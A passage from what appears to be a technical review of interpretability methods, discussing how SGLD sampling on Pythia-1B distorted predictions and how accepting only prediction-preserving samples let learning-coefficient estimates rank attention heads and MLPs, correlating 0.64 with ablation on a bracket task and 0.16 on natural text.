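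Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples described models that behaved differently from the trained one. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions dominated the sampling, and the results then contained almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues were estimating the learning coefficient, $\lambda$ in the formula above, but susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampling.

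They avoided the problem by accepting only samples that preserved the model's predictions. They then ranked all 144 attention heads and MLPs by their estimated learning coefficients on an artificial task of closing nested brackets. This ranking's correlation with a ranking by the effect of ablation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The first result is more encouraging than Baker and colleagues' comparison with ablation, but it concerns a component's overall importance to a task, not its effect on individual tokens.
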